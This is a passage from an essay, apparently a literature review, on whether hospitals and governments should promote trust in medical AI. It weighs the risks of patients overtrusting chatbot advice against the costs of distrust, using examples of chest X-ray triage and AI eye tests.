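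Patients also have trouble noticing wrong answers. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people medical answers from doctors and from an AI without saying which was which. They could not reliably tell the answers apart, and rated even the AI's inaccurate ones about as trustworthy as the doctors'. Reis and colleagues, however, found that people rated advice lower when they thought an AI was involved. Together, the two studies suggest that people judge medical advice more by its label and fluency than by its accuracy.

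Someone who follows a chatbot's advice because it reads well is like Ferrario and Loi's naive physician, except that she risks her own health. If she trusted the chatbot more, she would be more likely to follow its advice, whether it is good or bad.

### The case against promoting trust

Public bodies and technology companies often speak of a "public trust deficit" in AI and try to reduce it. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue that these efforts are at best ineffective and at worst dangerous, because trust can leave people vulnerable and promoting it diverts attention from what would justify it. They want governments first to make sure, through strong laws and regulators, that people can rely on medical AI. Trust might then develop as the deserved result of a good relationship.

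A patient who relies on the law still has to trust the people who enforce it, but the law gives her more protection than trust alone would. If a company harms her, she can demand compensation whether or not it wishes her well. On this view, governments that ask for trust now are doing so too early, since the European Union has postponed its main rules for medical AI until 2028.

O'Neill thinks that increasing trust is the wrong aim in general. In her 2013 talk *What we don't understand about trust*, she said that we should want more trust in people who are trustworthy but not in those who aren't. Bernard Madoff's investors, for example, trusted him with their savings, and he defrauded them. Organisations that want to be trusted should therefore first be trustworthy and then give people usable evidence of it. A clinic with an eye test could tell patients how often the program misses the disease.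 Some patients might then trust the test less, but O'Neill presumably wouldn't count that as a failure.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to the European Commission's expert group on AI, makes a harsher criticism. The group made "trustworthy AI" the central idea of its guidelines. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, quote him calling the idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also alleges ethics washing, in which companies and governments talk about ethics to avoid binding rules. He reported that he had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons that kill. The phrase was missing from the published guidelines, which listed some of these uses only as concerns.

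The two charges are independent. Zanotti and colleagues reject the first and defend the notion of trustworthy AI as a way to describe the ethical side of how people design and use a system. Even if they are right, a company could still put the word "trustworthy" on a poor product, and a law that used the word could protect patients even if Metzinger is right about the concept. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* accepts many of the criticisms but predicts that people will go on using the term. If they do, the useful question about a system called "trustworthy" is what its maker had to do to earn the label.

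*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) notes that lists of requirements for AI systems, including the European group's seven, do not settle whether people will trust a system that meets them or whether they should. For example, a requirement of human oversight does not specify how many errors the overseers must catch.

Zanotti has since argued against making trust a goal, though he still wants AI to be trustworthy. A summary of his argument appears in OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, a consultancy's page on his paper. He gives three reasons:

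- Trust depends on many contextual and non-rational factors that may have nothing to do with how trustworthy a system is.
- Some common ways of promoting trust are ethically questionable. The consultancy's example is giving a system humanlike features.
- Trust may lead people to rely without monitoring on systems whose risks are considerable and often unknown.

The third reason reveals a conflict in policies that promote trust in AI while requiring people to oversee it. If trust makes doctors check the AI less, a hospital that campaigns for trust undermines its own oversight. This holds even if Hatherley is right that trust involves more than low monitoring, because the conflict arises from what trust causes people to do.

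But it seems odd to call a system trustworthy and also say that nobody should trust it. In the 2023 paper, Zanotti and colleagues themselves took trustworthiness to be what justifies trust. The best answer is that a system may deserve trust partly because someone keeps monitoring it. A bridge is safe to drive over because engineers inspect it, so drivers can trust it but the engineers can't. Zanotti's argument is therefore strong against encouraging everyone, including a hospital's auditors, to trust a system, and weaker against letting some people trust a system that others monitor.

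### What distrust can cost

The main argument for trust is that people often have to act before they can be certain. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of 18 experts who began their work at a three-day workshop in Lausanne in 2022. They agreed that trust is a way of dealing with complex situations under uncertainty, in the hope of some benefit. They minimally define trusting a medical AI as giving it discretion over a particular healthcare task. This is close to Nickel's account, but leaves out the normative expectations that his includes.

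One of their five cases illustrates such discretion. A program writes the reports for chest X-rays it classifies as normal and sends possibly abnormal ones to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it flagged 99.8 percent of the abnormal images but recognised only 36.4 percent of the normal ones as normal.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal. At these rates, the program would report about 255 of the normal images itself and send nearly all the rest to radiologists. It would miss about one abnormal image in every 1,700 X-rays. The radiologists would have a quarter fewer images to read and more time for the difficult ones. A hospital that had confirmed these figures on its own patients but still had a radiologist reread all 255 would lose that time and catch very few errors. The panel also warns that radiologists may lose some of their skill if they accept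 the program's reports.

Distrust can also harm patients directly. In *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, Starke and Ienca (2022) examine cases of misplaced trust and distrust in AI rather than defining trust, and compare them with trust between doctors and patients. They consider both mistakes, whereas critics of trust mostly discuss misplaced trust. Many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist. If one of them refused an AI eye test because she distrusted it, she might lose her sight to a disease that doctors could have treated.

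Her distrust might still be reasonable. The panel discusses the algorithm that directed extra care away from Black patients, and recognises that some communities distrust health systems because of how those systems have treated them. A patient from such a community may be wrong about this eye test and still have good reason to distrust the institutions behind it, and telling her that her distrust is irrational would give her another reason.

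Starke and colleagues recommend concentrating on whether institutions use AI in a trustworthy way, and their panel did not conclude that hospitals should aim for more trust. Their reasons are that marketing can raise trust without improving anything, some patients have good grounds for distrust, and health systems are so large that a patient may not know whom she is supposed to trust. The panel took this position even though the organisers had recruited people who worked on trust in AI, so it leaned towards thinking trust a useful idea. However, it included no patients, 16 of its 18 members were based in Europe, and it deliberately left distrust for another paper.

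The panel and the critics of trust thus recommend much the same thing to hospitals, but they still disagree about the value of trust. The panel thinks well-founded trust is worth having because people won't use a helpful system without it. Kerasidou and colleagues could reply that people use many things they don't trust, provided that someone will be held responsible for any harm. Passengers who dislike an airline still board its planes, partly because regulators can ground the planes.

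Both may be right about different patients. Someone whose X-ray goes through the Finnish program doesn't need any attitude towards it, as long as the hospital has tested it and watches for errors. The patient deciding whether to have an eye test does need one, because the test can't help her if she refuses it. A nurse who wants her to accept could tell her how often the eye-test program is wrong and who monitors it, and offer to book the specialist instead. If the patient chooses the specialist, the nurse can make sure she has an appointment and a way to get there.
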